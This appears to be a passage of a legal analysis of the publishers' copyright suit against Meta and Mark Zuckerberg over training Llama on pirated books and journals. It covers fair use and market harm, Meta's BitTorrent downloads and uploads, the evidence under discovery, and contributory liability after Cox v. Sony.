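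The same argument would work against almost any unlicensed use. A critic who quotes a novel could have paid for the quotation, so the novelist could always claim a lost fee. To avoid this, Judge Chhabria held that courts should not count fees for a transformative use. He relied on Tresóna Multimedia v. Burbank High School (2020), in which the Ninth Circuit refused to count lost fees for a school choir's use of popular songs.

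This rule gives the first factor a lot of influence over the fourth. A finding that a use is transformative favours the copier under the first factor and also excludes the lost fees from the fourth. The publishers can fairly object that this leaves a real loss of income out of the analysis. But Tresóna binds Judge Chhabria, so they have to distinguish it rather than simply ask him to prefer another approach.

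### What Texaco could add

The publishers' best precedent is American Geophysical Union v. Texaco (1994). Texaco, an oil company, circulated scientific journals among its researchers. The case focused on one researcher, Donald Chickering, who had photocopied eight articles from the *Journal of Catalysis*, mostly to keep for later reference. By then, publishers had set up the Copyright Clearance Center, which sold companies permission to make such copies.

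The Second Circuit ruled against Texaco by two votes to one. To guard against circular reasoning, the majority counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Texaco could have bought permission through an existing system, so the majority treated the unpaid fees as harm. Judge Dennis Jacobs dissented, partly because he thought the majority's reasoning was still circular.

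The facts help Elsevier, which now publishes the *Journal of Catalysis*. Like Texaco, Meta is a large company that copied journal articles for its own research and development, and the publishers say a licensing market already exists.

Texaco is hard to apply here because Chickering copied the articles to consult them, which is what subscribers buy them for, and the court did not consider his use transformative. The Second Circuit distinguished Texaco on this ground in Bill Graham Archives v. Dorling Kindersley (2006). A publisher had printed small images of Grateful Dead concert posters in an illustrated history of the band after failing to agree on a licence. The court found the use transformative and refused to count the lost licence fees as market harm. Judge Chhabria cited Bill Graham in Kadrey but did not discuss Texaco.

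Texaco is therefore consistent with Judge Chhabria's ruling, and the publishers would have found it hard to win on training with it even in New York. They could try to limit the rule by quoting his own statement that "transformativeness isn't an on-off switch". If a use can be more or less transformative, perhaps lost fees should also be given more or less weight instead of none. The argument is reasonable, but he called Meta's training highly transformative, so it might not help them much even if he accepted it.

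The publishers could make better use of Texaco by applying it to Llama's outputs. An engineer who gets a copy of a journal article from Llama and reads it at work is using it much as Chickering did. The lost fee would then be the ordinary price of a copy, and the court would not have to decide whether training needs a licence. But this argument depends on evidence that Llama reproduces the articles, and in the publishers' examples from journals, Llama invents or paraphrases material rather than copying at length.

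Judges in other AI cases have disagreed about whether lost licence fees for AI training count as market harm. In Bartz, Judge Alsup said they did not, as Judge Chhabria did in Kadrey. In the trial court's decision in Thomson Reuters v. Ross (2025), Judge Stephanos Bibas counted harm to a potential market for AI training data, but he had found that Ross's use was not transformative. The Copyright Office's May 2025 report also supported counting lost fees where a licensing market exists or is likely to develop.

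### Meta's abandoned licence talks

The publishers and Judge Chhabria differ on why Meta stopped trying to license books. According to the judge, Meta wanted licences, and its head of generative AI discussed spending up to $100 million on them. Meta found that book publishers usually did not hold the rights to license AI training, because authors had kept them, and that no organisation licensed these rights collectively. Some publishers ignored its approaches, and only one proposed a price. After the question went to Zuckerberg in spring 2023, Meta decided to train on books it had already downloaded from LibGen. It gave up on licensing after confirming that LibGen contained most of the works it might have bought.

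The publishers allege that between January and April 2023, Meta discussed raising its data-licensing budget from $17 million to $200 million. They say Meta abruptly stopped its licensing efforts in early April, when employees referred the decision to Zuckerberg and the licensing team was then told orally to stop work. They quote one employee as warning that if Meta licensed a single book, "we won't be able to lean into the fair use strategy".

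The publishers go further than this evidence when they say that Meta dropped the talks on Zuckerberg's "personal instruction". The sequence of events makes that plausible, but they do not quote an order from him. Both explanations could be partly true. Meta may have found licensing difficult and then noticed that using pirated copies would avoid the difficulty and the cost.

Even clear proof that Zuckerberg stopped the talks would do little to support the claim about lost fees. In Campbell, the Supreme Court said that asking for permission to copy is not an admission that permission is needed, since the request may just be an attempt to avoid a lawsuit. The court in Bill Graham applied similar reasoning to the failed talks over the concert posters. The employee's remark may reveal Meta's legal strategy, but a company can plan to rely on fair use and still be right that it applies. The evidence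 could matter more if Meta loses, because a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that a defendant wilfully infringed.

### What AI companies pay for books and journals

The publishers describe a growing market for training licences. Meta itself obtained four licences from publishers of African-language books in 2022, and has since made agreements with Fox News, CNN and USA Today. Microsoft has announced a marketplace where publishers can set terms for the use of their work. The publishers' complaint gives no prices for any of these deals, but some figures from other deals are public:

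- HarperCollins offered authors $5,000 a title for a three-year licence in November 2024, with half going to the author and half to the publisher. News reports identified the buyer as Microsoft.
- Informa, which owns the academic publisher Taylor & Francis, expected more than $75 million from AI agreements in 2024.
- Wiley, which publishes academic books and journals, reported $40 million in AI licensing revenue for the year ending in April 2025, compared with $23 million the year before.

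Anthropic's settlement with authors in Bartz, at about $3,000 a book, is a less useful guide to lost licence fees because it compensated them for past piracy and did not license future training.

At HarperCollins's price, $200 million would have bought licences for 40,000 books. Books3 alone contains nearly 200,000, which would have cost almost $1 billion. The comparison is rough, because a buyer of that many books might negotiate a lower price, and popular authors might demand a higher one. But it suggests that Meta's proposed budget would not have covered everything it took, and that Meta could have afforded licensing, given the revenue it expected from generative AI.

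In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria found Meta's argument that this market could not develop "hard to believe", and he expected publishers to obtain the necessary rights from their authors. More licensing deals would not overcome his circularity objection. But if the publishers defeat Meta's fair use defence on another ground, the deals could help them calculate damages, because courts can use the price of a licence to estimate what an infringer should have paid.

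### Which argument has the better chance

Direct substitution has a better chance than lost licence fees before Judge Chhabria. He has already accepted it as a valid legal argument, and the publishers can strengthen the evidence by testing Llama on their own works. A few textbooks look most promising, because students can use a copied section, or a study guide that closely follows the book, instead of the whole book. The journal articles and novels look weaker unless further tests reveal much more copied text. Even for the textbooks, the publishers would probably have to win decisively on market harm, as he required of the Kadrey plaintiffs.

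The argument about lost licence fees will probably fail again before the same judge. The publishers should still make it so that they can raise it on appeal, where a larger panel of Ninth Circuit judges or the Supreme Court could reconsider the rule in Tresóna. An ordinary three-judge panel would normally have to follow Tresóna. But it could decide that AI training is less transformative than Judge Chhabria thought, which would make Texaco much more useful to the publishers.

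## Downloading and sharing pirated copies

The publishers' claims about pirated copies do not depend on what Llama can generate. Meta may have infringed copyright by downloading a novel, and again by uploading parts of it to strangers, even if Llama never reduced the novel's sales. In Kadrey, Meta won on the downloads, but Judge Chhabria has since described that question as difficult. He has not yet ruled on the uploads.

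### How BitTorrent works

As Judge Chhabria explained in his June 2025 opinion, Meta torrented the shadow libraries to get very large datasets quickly without slowing its own networks. BitTorrent spreads the work over many computers:

1. Someone who has the files creates a torrent, which lists the files, divides them into pieces and gives each piece a digital fingerprint.
2. Another user opens the torrent in a program called a client. The client finds other computers, known as peers, that are sharing the same files. Together they form a swarm.
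3. The client downloads different pieces from different peers and checks each piece against its fingerprint.
4. Once the client has a complete piece, it can upload that piece to peers who lack it, while its own download continues. The parties in Kadrey call this leeching, although elsewhere the word usually means taking files without sharing them.
5. When all the pieces have arrived, the client has complete copies of the files. If the user leaves it running, it goes on uploading, which is called seeding.

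BitTorrent clients send pieces mainly to peers who send pieces back. They temporarily refuse other peers, which is called choking. But clients also send some pieces to peers chosen at random, and seeders need nothing in return, so a user who uploads nothing can often still finish the download, only more slowly. The publishers therefore slightly overstate the effect of choking when they say in their *Class Action Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* that it prevents people from downloading without contributing.

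In Columbia Pictures v. Fung (2013), a case about websites that helped people find pirated films, the Ninth Circuit confirmed that downloading infringes the reproduction right and uploading infringes the distribution right. A BitTorrent user normally does both, so they can infringe both rights in the same book.

Many judges require proof that a copy reached someone, so showing that Meta's computers offered the publishers' books may not be enough. Meta might also argue that it uploaded only pieces, but a single piece can contain a whole book, because a piece in a large torrent is often several megabytes and the text of a novel usually takes up about one megabyte.

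### What the publishers allege and what Meta has accepted

Much of the publishers' account comes from the Kadrey record. In that case, Meta did not dispute the main facts about its downloads, but the amounts and the uploading are less settled.

| Subject | What the publishers allege | What Meta accepted or argued in Kadrey |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | LibGen, Books3, Anna's Archive, Sci-Hub and others | Did not dispute torrenting LibGen and Anna's Archive, or training on Books3 |
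| Amount downloaded | More than 267 terabytes | The figure comes from the authors' filings |
| Amount uploaded | 40.42 terabytes between April and July 2024, according to Meta's logs | Disputed whether it had uploaded anything, and how much |
| Settings | Meta left the default sharing settings on | A Meta engineer wrote a script to prevent seeding, but apparently not leeching |
| Concealment | Meta masked its IP addresses | The publishers rely on internal messages |

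TorrentFreak's *Meta's BitTorrent Uploads of 'Pirate Library' Data Equaled 30% of Downloads* reports that the Kadrey plaintiffs had already put the total at 267.4 terabytes or more. The publishers equate this with hundreds of millions of publications. Elsewhere in the complaint, they equate 40 terabytes with about 5 million long books, and at that rate 267 terabytes would hold only about 33 million. The larger number is possible if most of the files were short journal articles. But terabytes are a poor guide to the number of works, because scanned pages take up much more space than text. The total may also count some works twice, since Anna's Archive includes LibGen, which Meta also downloaded separately.

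Holland & Knight says Meta trained Llama on the 267 terabytes, but the publishers allege only that Meta torrented that much. All the training data for the first Llama model came to about 5 terabytes, judging by the publishers' figures for Common Crawl. The text extracted from a scanned book takes up far less space than the scan, so much of the gap may have an innocent explanation. But if Meta downloaded many works it never used, its argument that the downloads were for training is weaker.

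The allegation about IP addresses also depends on how BitTorrent works. Peers in a swarm can see one another's IP addresses, which identify their internet connections, so copyright owners can join a swarm and record who is sharing their work. The publishers quote an internal message about avoiding the risk of someone tracing the activity to Facebook's servers. They also quote an employee who thought that seeding "could be legally not OK".

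Holland & Knight read these allegations as an attempt to defeat fair use under Bartz and to prove wilfulness, which would allow higher damages. The allegations are much more useful for proving wilfulness, because Judge Chhabria doubted that a copier's good or bad faith should have much effect on fair use, and Judge Alsup said he did not base his decision on Anthropic's bad faith.

An adult film studio is also suing Meta over downloads. Law360's *Meta Must Face Porn Studio's IP Suit Over AI Training* reports that a California federal judge let the case proceed in June 2026 because the studio's allegations were enough to infer a "coordinated effort" to gather data. The publishers start from a better position because Meta has not disputed that it torrented the two main book collections.

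### Two judges on pirated sources

Judge Chhabria accepted that downloading a book is a different use from training on it, but he judged the download by its ultimate purpose. He said that a researcher who downloads books from a shadow library, a site that hosts pirated copies, solely to write an article about shadow libraries would almost certainly be making fair use of them. He acknowledged that Meta could have obtained books elsewhere more easily than the researcher could.

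The authors replied that not all of Meta's downloads were for training. Meta had first downloaded LibGen in October 2022 to find out whether the books were useful. Judge Chhabria thought this was a reasonable first step towards training a model. The authors also claimed that Meta had downloaded some copies it never used. Their only evidence was one employee's statement that she did not know whether Meta had used every copy of LibGen. Two other employees said they knew of no unused downloads, apart from experiments related to training.

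Judge Alsup had much clearer evidence of unused copies in Bartz. His *Order on Fair Use* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025) describes how Anthropic downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books and kept them all as a general research library, including books it had decided not to train on. He treated building that library as a separate use and found that all four fair use factors weighed against it. Anthropic later settled, so no appeals court reviewed his reasoning.

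Judge Alsup distinguished several cases that AI developers often cite. In Google Books, Google had scanned copies that libraries already owned lawfully, and in Sega, Accolade had bought the game cartridges it studied. He was willing to excuse extra copies made in the course of a fair use, but he did not think this entitled a company to a free first copy.

The judges also disagreed about how much the sales lost to downloading mattered. Judge Alsup said pirated copies displaced demand for the authors' books "copy for copy", and asked what would happen if everyone with a research purpose could take books this way. Judge Chhabria thought the loss of isolated sales to AI developers could not outweigh such a transformative use. His view is easier to accept for one novelist, who may have lost the price of a single book, than for a publisher with a large catalogue.

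Elsevier may have the best answer to Judge Chhabria. It sells journal access to companies, and Meta allegedly took journal articles in bulk for its own research. A lost corporate subscription is worth much more than a lost paperback sale. But Meta could reply that an ordinary subscription would not have allowed it to copy the whole database for training. The loss would look more like a lost licence fee, which he does not count as harm.

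The judges disagreed partly because the evidence differed. Anthropic had resisted disclosing which books it used for training, and because it had asked for summary judgment, Judge Alsup held the gaps in the record against it. In Kadrey, Judge Chhabria held a similar gap against the authors. If the publishers can show that Meta kept a large collection for other purposes, they can ask him to rule against Meta without abandoning his own approach.

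### Why the publishers plead separate counts

Because the counts are separate, the publishers could win on the downloads or the uploads even if the training was fair use. They must prove for every count that they own or control the relevant copyrights, but the other things they must prove differ by count.

| Count | What the publishers need to show | Meta's likely answer |
|---|---|---|
| Downloading by torrent | Meta downloaded collections containing their works | The downloads were for training, which was fair use |
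| Web-scraped datasets | The datasets contained their works | This was ordinary web data, also copied for training |
| Training | Meta copied their works again while preparing and using the data | Training is highly transformative |
| Uploading by torrent | Meta sent their works to other users | Nothing proves that it sent these works, and any uploading was part of a fair use |

The first count is probably the easiest to prove, because the publishers can search the pirate collections for their titles. The claim over web scrapes will be harder. The publishers say the C4 dataset includes text from Z-Library, from the pirate sites OceanofPDF and WeLib, and from at least 27 sites that the US government has identified as markets for piracy and counterfeits. They also point out that the copyright symbol appears more than 200 million times in C4, but this is weak evidence that the dataset contains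 books, since ordinary web pages often have a copyright notice. The publishers will need to find their own works in the data and show that the text is more than a preview or a review.

Meta also has a better defense for the scrapes than for LibGen. It chose LibGen because LibGen was full of books, but any pirated books in Common Crawl came mixed with billions of ordinary pages. In Perfect 10 v. Amazon (2007), the Ninth Circuit thought Google's image search was likely to be fair use even though some of the images it indexed came from websites that had pirated them. Judge Alsup distinguished that case from Bartz because Google had copied the pirated images only incidentally. Meta can argue that it also copied any pirated books in Common Crawl incidentally, though the publishers allege that it knew what the data contained.

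Some of the claims may be too late. A copyright owner has three years to sue, and the publishers filed in May 2026, more than three years after Meta first downloaded LibGen and released the first Llama model. In the Ninth Circuit, the three years can start when the owner discovers the infringement or reasonably should have discovered it. That rule helps the publishers with LibGen, because they allege that Meta hid its use. It helps less with Books3, which Meta publicly named as a source in February 2023. The publishers might argue that the proposed class action in Kadrey paused the deadline. They can also still sue over more recent copying, including the Anna's Archive downloads of 2024.

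The Copyright Act allows one award of statutory damages for each work, however many times the defendant infringed it. If Meta copied a textbook from LibGen, copied it again in training and then uploaded it, the publisher gets a single award for that textbook. Winning on one count could therefore bring the publishers almost as much money as winning on all four. But they would probably need to win on training to get the court to restrict the Llama models.

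### The claim that survived in Kadrey

The authors learned about the torrenting late. In January 2025, Judge Chhabria let them add claims about it and ordered Meta to testify about seeding, according to PayAuthors' *Judge lets authors amend their complaint against Meta to add claims* (2026). He found that they had not waited too long, because an earlier reference to torrenting in the case had indicated that Meta was not doing it. Meta later admitted that it had withheld relevant documents until after the deadline for exchanging evidence, and Chhabria gave the authors more time to investigate.

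When Judge Chhabria ruled on training in June 2025, the evidence on the distribution claim was still incomplete. In July he let the parties work out a schedule for arguing the claim (Mealey's, *Judge Allows Briefing On Surviving Distribution Claim After AI Copyright Rulings*, 2025). The first brief is not due until December 2026.

Judge Chhabria has blamed the authors' lawyers for some of the gaps. At a hearing in November 2025, he told them that distribution was their only remaining claim and that their own side was the main reason the record might be incomplete, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judge Wary of Authors' Bid for More Meta Records in AI Lawsuit* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Authors Ask to Update Meta AI Copyright Suit With Torrent Claim* (2025) reports that a month later, the authors said they had just received "consequential evidence" about the torrenting and asked to add a claim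 for contributory infringement. He allowed the new claim in 2026.

Meta has also changed its position. In 2025 it mainly argued that nobody had proved it uploaded the authors' books. Van der Sar explains in *Rightsholders Can't Use OpenAI and Anthropic to Dismantle Meta's Seeding Defense* that Meta later added that any uploading was "part-and-parcel" of a fair use. Meta said that BitTorrent was a more efficient and reliable way to get the datasets, and the only way to get Anna's Archive in bulk. It called any sharing "an inherent characteristic of the BitTorrent protocol", because BitTorrent users upload to one another by design.

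This argument addresses an exception Judge Chhabria left open. He wrote that he would have to consider distribution separately from reproduction, unless perhaps Meta could not acquire the books without distributing them. He added that this exception did not appear to apply, citing testimony that users could change the settings so that leeching did not always occur.

The script against seeding also hurts Meta, because it shows that the company could stop at least some uploading. But it does not prove that Meta could have stopped leeching, which is uploading during a download. The authors say Meta chose not to try because its downloads would have been slower. If they are right, Meta uploaded the books for convenience, and its claim that it had to upload them fails.

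Even if Meta had no choice, its defence has a serious weakness, because the people who received the books were not training Llama and got the complete text for free. This looks much more like the copying in Hachette, where the Internet Archive offered readers free substitutes, than like the training that Judge Chhabria approved. A company that would have to give away other people's books to make fair use of them could buy them instead.

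### Proving which books Meta uploaded

Meta's other answer, that it may not have uploaded these particular books, is harder to overcome. An expert for the Kadrey authors put its uploads at 30% of its downloads, which matches the figures the publishers give for April to July 2024:

40.42 ÷ 134.6 = 0.30

If Meta's uploads were spread at random over everything it downloaded, and each book fitted into one piece, Meta would have sent each piece an average of 0.3 times. The chance that it sent a particular book at least once would be 1 − e^(−0.3), or about 26%. But if Meta had downloaded all 27 of the publishers' sample works in those months, the chance that it sent none of them would be e^(−0.3 × 27), or about 0.03%.

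The publishers could therefore be almost certain that Meta had uploaded some of their books without being able to prove that it uploaded any particular one. In a civil case, a plaintiff has to show that a claim is more likely true than not, and a 26% chance falls well short. The chance would be higher for a large scanned textbook. If the book was spread over six pieces, there would be about an 83% chance that Meta uploaded at least one of them, although it might have sent only part of the book. Uploads were probably uneven as well, because some torrents attract many more users than others. To prove that Meta uploaded a particular book, the publishers need records of individual torrents.

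In August 2026, plaintiffs in three related cases demanded torrenting records from OpenAI and Anthropic, hoping to show that one of Meta's rivals had downloaded shadow libraries without uploading. The plaintiffs were Chicken Soup for the Soul, the academic publisher Cognella, and Cambronne, the journalist John Carreyrou's company. Cognella (2026) had accused Meta of distributing books by torrent and helping other users infringe.

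Magistrate Judge Thomas Hixson, who handles disputes over evidence in these cases, denied the request in September. He reasoned that the plaintiffs' expert could test whether a BitTorrent client could download without uploading. The denial may not have hurt the plaintiffs much, because Anthropic's lawyers wrote in opposing the request that BitTorrent clients differ in their ability to suppress uploading, both during and after a download. If so, uploading depends on the program a user chooses and is not inherent in BitTorrent.

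Judge Hixson was more receptive to a request for Meta's own records. On 11 September, he ordered Meta to give the Kadrey authors the command histories of every server it had used for torrenting, including virtual machines and servers rented from Amazon. These histories list the commands an operator typed, so they could show which torrent client Meta installed and whether anyone changed the upload settings. Van der Sar reports that the authors also hope to learn which works Meta torrented.

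He went further on 19 October, according to PayAuthors' *Magistrate judge orders Meta to name everyone who decided to download LibGen* (2026), and ordered Meta to identify everyone who made or approved the decisions to obtain the shadow-library datasets containing Entrepreneur Media's works, to use BitTorrent, and to seed or not to seed. Meta must also say what it did with downloaded works that it never used for training, and explain how it acquired nine terabytes of shadow-library data that it deleted on or about 13 July 2023.

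Meta deleted the files six days after the first Kadrey authors sued. The timing looks bad, but Meta may have an ordinary explanation, and the order contains no accusation that it destroyed evidence. Deleting the files could help Meta distinguish itself from Anthropic, which planned to keep its library forever. But if Meta deleted books it had never used, the authors will have better evidence that some of the downloads had nothing to do with training, an argument that failed in June 2025.

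### What the publishers can reuse

Judge Hixson's October order covered Kadrey and four related suits. It did not cover the publishers' case, because Judge Chhabria related that case to Kadrey only three days later. The publishers will have to ask for the same material, but they should have a good argument for getting it, since Meta has already had to collect it for other plaintiffs who complain of the same downloads.

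Meta's answers about who approved the torrenting could help the publishers' separate claim against Zuckerberg. Among the publishers, Elsevier should be most interested in the answers about Scimag, LibGen's collection of journal articles. The Kadrey authors had little reason to investigate Scimag because their case concerns books. Meta has to say who decided whether and how to seed when it downloaded that collection.

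The publishers can also reuse the research on how BitTorrent clients work, though they will need their own experts to match the torrents to the publishers' works. They should ask for records early, given Judge Chhabria's complaints about the Kadrey lawyers. If he rejects Meta's "inherent characteristic" defence in another case, the publishers can cite his reasoning in their own case.

Evidence of uploading might also help the publishers with the downloading count. Judge Chhabria said that Meta's use of shadow libraries would count against it under the fourth factor if it had helped other people get copyrighted books without paying, but the authors in Kadrey offered no evidence that it had. He also doubted that any computing power Meta contributed to BitTorrent had helped people pirate books, because books make up less than 1% of torrented material. But people in a swarm exchange pieces of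 only the files in that torrent, so anything Meta uploaded while torrenting LibGen went to other people downloading LibGen, not to people downloading films. If the publishers explain this and can show how much Meta sent, they can answer a point the authors lost.

### Project Vellum

Meta may since have found a lawful way to get books. On 19 October 2026, 231 authors filed four suits alleging that from about mid-2025 it bought printed books in bulk, scanned them and used them to train its Muse models. They call this operation Project Vellum and say Meta disclosed it in written answers in the related cases, according to PayAuthors' *231 authors file four parallel suits against Meta over Llama and Muse* (2026). PayAuthors also reports that Judge Chhabria has since taken over two of those suits.

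The authors argue that buying one copy of a book did not give Meta permission to scan it and train on it. Judge Alsup rejected a similar argument in Bartz. He held that Anthropic could replace its purchased print books with digital copies because it destroyed the originals and did not share the scans. Meta would need to show that it handled its copies similarly.

Project Vellum gives the publishers useful evidence that Meta could buy books on a very large scale when it wanted to. Judge Alsup said that a later purchase would not excuse an earlier theft, though it might affect the amount of damages. But the project could also weaken the publishers' case over Muse Spark, one of the models in the suit. If Meta trained that model on purchased books, their piracy complaints may not apply to it. They would then have to rely on the harm the model does to their sales, which Judge Chhabria considers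 more important than where the books came from.

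## Zuckerberg's personal liability and the removal of copyright notices

The publishers don't need new evidence of lost sales for their contributory claim against Mark Zuckerberg or their claim over copyright management information. But both claims require an underlying infringement, so a ruling that Meta's copying was fair use could defeat them.

### How Cox v. Sony narrowed contributory infringement

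For decades, lower courts applied the test from Gershwin Publishing v. Columbia Artists Management (1971), under which a person was liable if they knew of someone else's infringement and induced, caused or materially contributed to it. A company could therefore be liable for continuing to serve customers it knew were infringing.

The Supreme Court narrowed the test for contributory infringement on 25 March 2026 in Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment. Music companies had sued Cox, an internet provider, because its subscribers were sharing pirated songs, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The Fourth Circuit threw out part of that verdict but still held Cox liable for contributory infringement because it kept serving known infringers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement*. The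 Supreme Court reversed. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven justices, held that a provider is liable only if it intended people to use its service for infringement, and that knowing about the infringement is not enough. As SCOTUSblog explains, a copyright owner can prove this intent only by showing that the provider induced the infringement or tailored the service to it.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but wanted to leave room for other forms of secondary liability, according to AIPLA's *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music* (2026). Bloomberg Law's *High Court Should’ve Done More Than Pick Winner in Copyright Case* criticizes the majority for not mentioning Gershwin, which leaves lower courts to work out whether any of the old test survives.

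Zuckerberg did not sell Meta a service, so the publishers will probably have to show that he induced Meta to infringe. They sued six weeks after Cox and seem to have drafted the claim with that decision in mind. Their *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that he "actively encouraged" the torrenting by "authorizing, approving, and/or directing" it. An order to torrent LibGen would be a clear case of inducement. Approving a plan that employees had proposed would be a weaker one, although it could matter just as much if they needed his approval to go ahead.

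Encouragement inside a company can probably count as inducement. In Nazemian v. NVIDIA, authors accused the chipmaker of giving customers scripts for downloading a dataset that included pirated books. NVIDIA argued that inducement requires advertising or promotion. The judge disagreed and treated advertising as only one example of an inducing act, according to Loeb & Loeb's *Nazemian v. NVIDIA Corporation* (2026). He was deciding only whether the authors had alleged enough to continue, so they still have to prove their claim.

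### What the publishers can show about Zuckerberg

Much of the evidence comes from internal messages and testimony that the Kadrey plaintiffs obtained. The publishers say that when engineers struggled to find enough training data, Zuckerberg "demanded a solution". They also quote an employee who, in April 2023, described a decision as coming "[a]fter a prior escalation to MZ" (Zuckerberg's initials), and they say this was the decision to torrent from a pirate site. Meta dropped its licence talks at about the same time.

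The word "escalation" shows that a question reached Zuckerberg, but not what he was told or what he answered. To prove either, the publishers will need the rest of the message or a witness who was there.

The dates also pose a problem for the publishers. They say employees asked Zuckerberg whether to license or pirate books "[p]rior to torrenting", but by their own account Meta had already torrented more than two million publications from LibGen in 2022, months before employees asked him. The 2023 message cannot show that he encouraged those downloads. It might support a claim about the later LibGen downloads, and perhaps about Anna's Archive in 2024 if his approval covered pirate libraries in general. The publishers allege that he and other executives authorised all 267 terabytes, but they quote no document in which he did so.

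Zuckerberg might also have approved LibGen without approving BitTorrent. The publishers say that in spring 2023 Meta first tried to download LibGen directly from its website, and that employees turned to torrenting because this was too slow. If engineers made that choice themselves, he may have encouraged the copying but not the uploads, and the contributory claim covers only torrenting.

Other allegations concern how closely he follows Meta's AI work. He recruited people for the Llama team himself and, according to Meta's president, recently moved his desk into the AI lab. A jury might doubt that a chief executive this involved knew nothing about an important source of training data. But the location of his desk in 2026 is weak evidence of what he approved three years earlier.

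According to Meta's *Administrative Motion to Quash Apex Deposition* (2026), Zuckerberg testified in Kadrey in December 2024 that he had not heard of LibGen, and denied knowing that employees had torrented works for AI training or removed CMI. If a jury believes him, the publishers will struggle to prove that he intended any infringement. They could argue that he knew the books were pirated without knowing the name of the collection, or that he deliberately avoided finding out. The Supreme Court treated deliberate ignorance as knowledge in Global-Tech v. SEB (2011), a case about inducing patent infringement.

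### Whether approval makes a chief executive liable

Zuckerberg's lawyers can correctly argue that a chief executive doesn't infringe copyright just because his company does. But the Ninth Circuit held in Committee for Idaho's High Desert v. Yost (1996) that company officers are generally liable for torts they authorise, direct or take part in, even when they act for the company, and courts treat copyright infringement as a kind of tort. An executive who approved downloads from a site he knew to be a pirate library might therefore be liable, though approving a budget for training data probably wouldn't be enough.

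The rule in Yost may help the publishers more with their other counts than with the contributory one. The publishers also name Zuckerberg as a direct infringer in all four reproduction and distribution counts. Under Yost, authorising the copying might be enough to make him liable, whereas Cox appears to require inducement. His lawyers could reply that Cox recognised only two kinds of liability for someone else's infringement, contributory and vicarious, and that a person who approves copying without doing any must fit into one of them. The publishers could answer that Yost makes officers responsible for their own wrongdoing, and that the defendant in Cox was a company sued over its customers' conduct.

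The publishers also have some support in the Copyright Act, which gives owners the exclusive rights "to do and to authorize" copying and distribution. But in Subafilms v. MGM-Pathe (1994), the Ninth Circuit read "to authorize" as referring to contributory infringement, so Cox may govern this argument too.

The publishers pleaded no such alternative for the web scrapes or the training, so Zuckerberg would no longer be a defendant on those counts if the court decided he was not a direct infringer.

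The publishers have not pleaded vicarious infringement either, although some of their allegations fit it. A person is vicariously liable if they have the right and ability to supervise the infringer and gain a direct financial benefit from the infringement, even if they don't know about it. The publishers allege that Zuckerberg had "ultimate control" over Llama and that Meta's AI products raised the value of his shares. A judge might consider a higher share price too indirect a benefit, but a vicarious claim would avoid the dispute over what Zuckerberg knew. Cox did not change the rules for vicarious liability, because the Supreme Court had agreed to review only the contributory claim.

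The transfer to the Northern District of California probably removed another possible defence, that the court lacks power over Zuckerberg personally. The publishers had to explain why a New York court had that power, but he works in the California district, at Meta's headquarters in Menlo Park.

### The order that Zuckerberg testify again

Entrepreneur Media, Chicken Soup for the Soul, Cambronne and Cognella, plaintiffs in four related cases, also wanted to question Zuckerberg. They sued only Meta, but they too say he authorised the use of LibGen.

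On 6 August 2026, Meta asked the court to block Zuckerberg's deposition (questioning under oath before trial). It relied on the apex doctrine, which protects senior executives from harassment by opposing lawyers. Under the version Meta cited, plaintiffs must show that the executive has unique first-hand knowledge and that they have already tried less intrusive ways to get the information. Meta said that Zuckerberg had already testified for four and a half hours in Kadrey and that the plaintiffs had found no later document to justify a second session. It had also agreed to provide six company witnesses to cover more than 40 topics. If Zuckerberg had to testify, Meta wanted a two-hour limit and a later date.

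The judge ruled on 11 August that Zuckerberg must sit for a deposition, according to Mealey's *Judge Says Mark Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Cases* (2026). Law360's *Zuckerberg Must Sit For Deposition In AI Copyright Suits* reports that the judge accepted the plaintiffs' argument that Zuckerberg has first-hand knowledge of company decisions about AI development. Meta had lost a similar dispute in Kadrey in 2024. ABC News' *Mark Zuckerberg faces deposition in AI copyright lawsuit from Sarah Silverman* reported that Magistrate Judge Hixson found enough evidence in that case that Zuckerberg was the "principal decision maker" for Meta's AI platforms.

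Neither judge decided that Zuckerberg had done anything unlawful, and knowing about a decision does not by itself make a person liable for it. But the rulings help the publishers, because any useful testimony in the four cases could support their own case. The publishers should also find it easier to question Zuckerberg themselves, because the apex doctrine is meant for executives whose companies are in litigation, and he is himself a defendant in their suit.

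### The different contributory claim in Kadrey

The Kadrey authors also have a contributory infringement claim, but theirs is against Meta. They say that by uploading pieces of their books, Meta helped other BitTorrent users infringe.

| | Elsevier | Kadrey |
|---|---|---|
| Defendant | Zuckerberg | Meta |
| Direct infringer | Meta | Other BitTorrent users |
| Alleged contribution | Approving or directing the torrenting | Uploading pieces of books while downloading |
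| Likely dispute over intent | What Zuckerberg knew and approved | Whether Meta meant to help other users or only to get the books |

Judge Chhabria of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California "reluctantly" let the authors add this claim on 25 March 2026, hours after the Supreme Court decided Cox. In his order, he said their lawyers had no excuse for waiting, since they had known the basic facts when they added the distribution claim more than a year earlier, and he called their explanation "doubletalk". The lawyers had apparently not thought of the new claim until they saw Entrepreneur Media's complaint.

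He did so mainly to protect other authors. If he certified a class for the distribution claim and Meta then won at trial, the judgment might prevent class members from bringing a contributory claim over the same uploads. He thought the contributory claim might be the stronger of the two, because Meta might have a defence to distribution based on how torrenting works. Meta could argue, for example, that it sent only pieces of books. That argument would be weaker against the contributory claim, since a piece can help another user assemble a complete pirated copy. Adding the claim also did little harm to Meta, which already had to defend itself against the same claim from Entrepreneur Media.

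The publishers' case has the same gap. They plead distribution against Meta but not contributory infringement, even though they sued six weeks after this order and also want to represent a class. They would be wise to ask to add the claim while the case is still early.

The claim may not survive *Cox*. Ritti and Whitford (2026), in *Cox ruling in US clouds contributory infringement claims against AI companies*, expect Meta to argue that BitTorrent has many lawful uses and that any uploading was incidental. The plaintiffs can answer that Cox merely supplied internet connections, whereas Meta itself sent out pirated books. But they also have to prove intent, and the script that a Meta engineer wrote to prevent seeding helps Meta on that point, because a company that tried to limit its uploads probably did not want other people to have the books.

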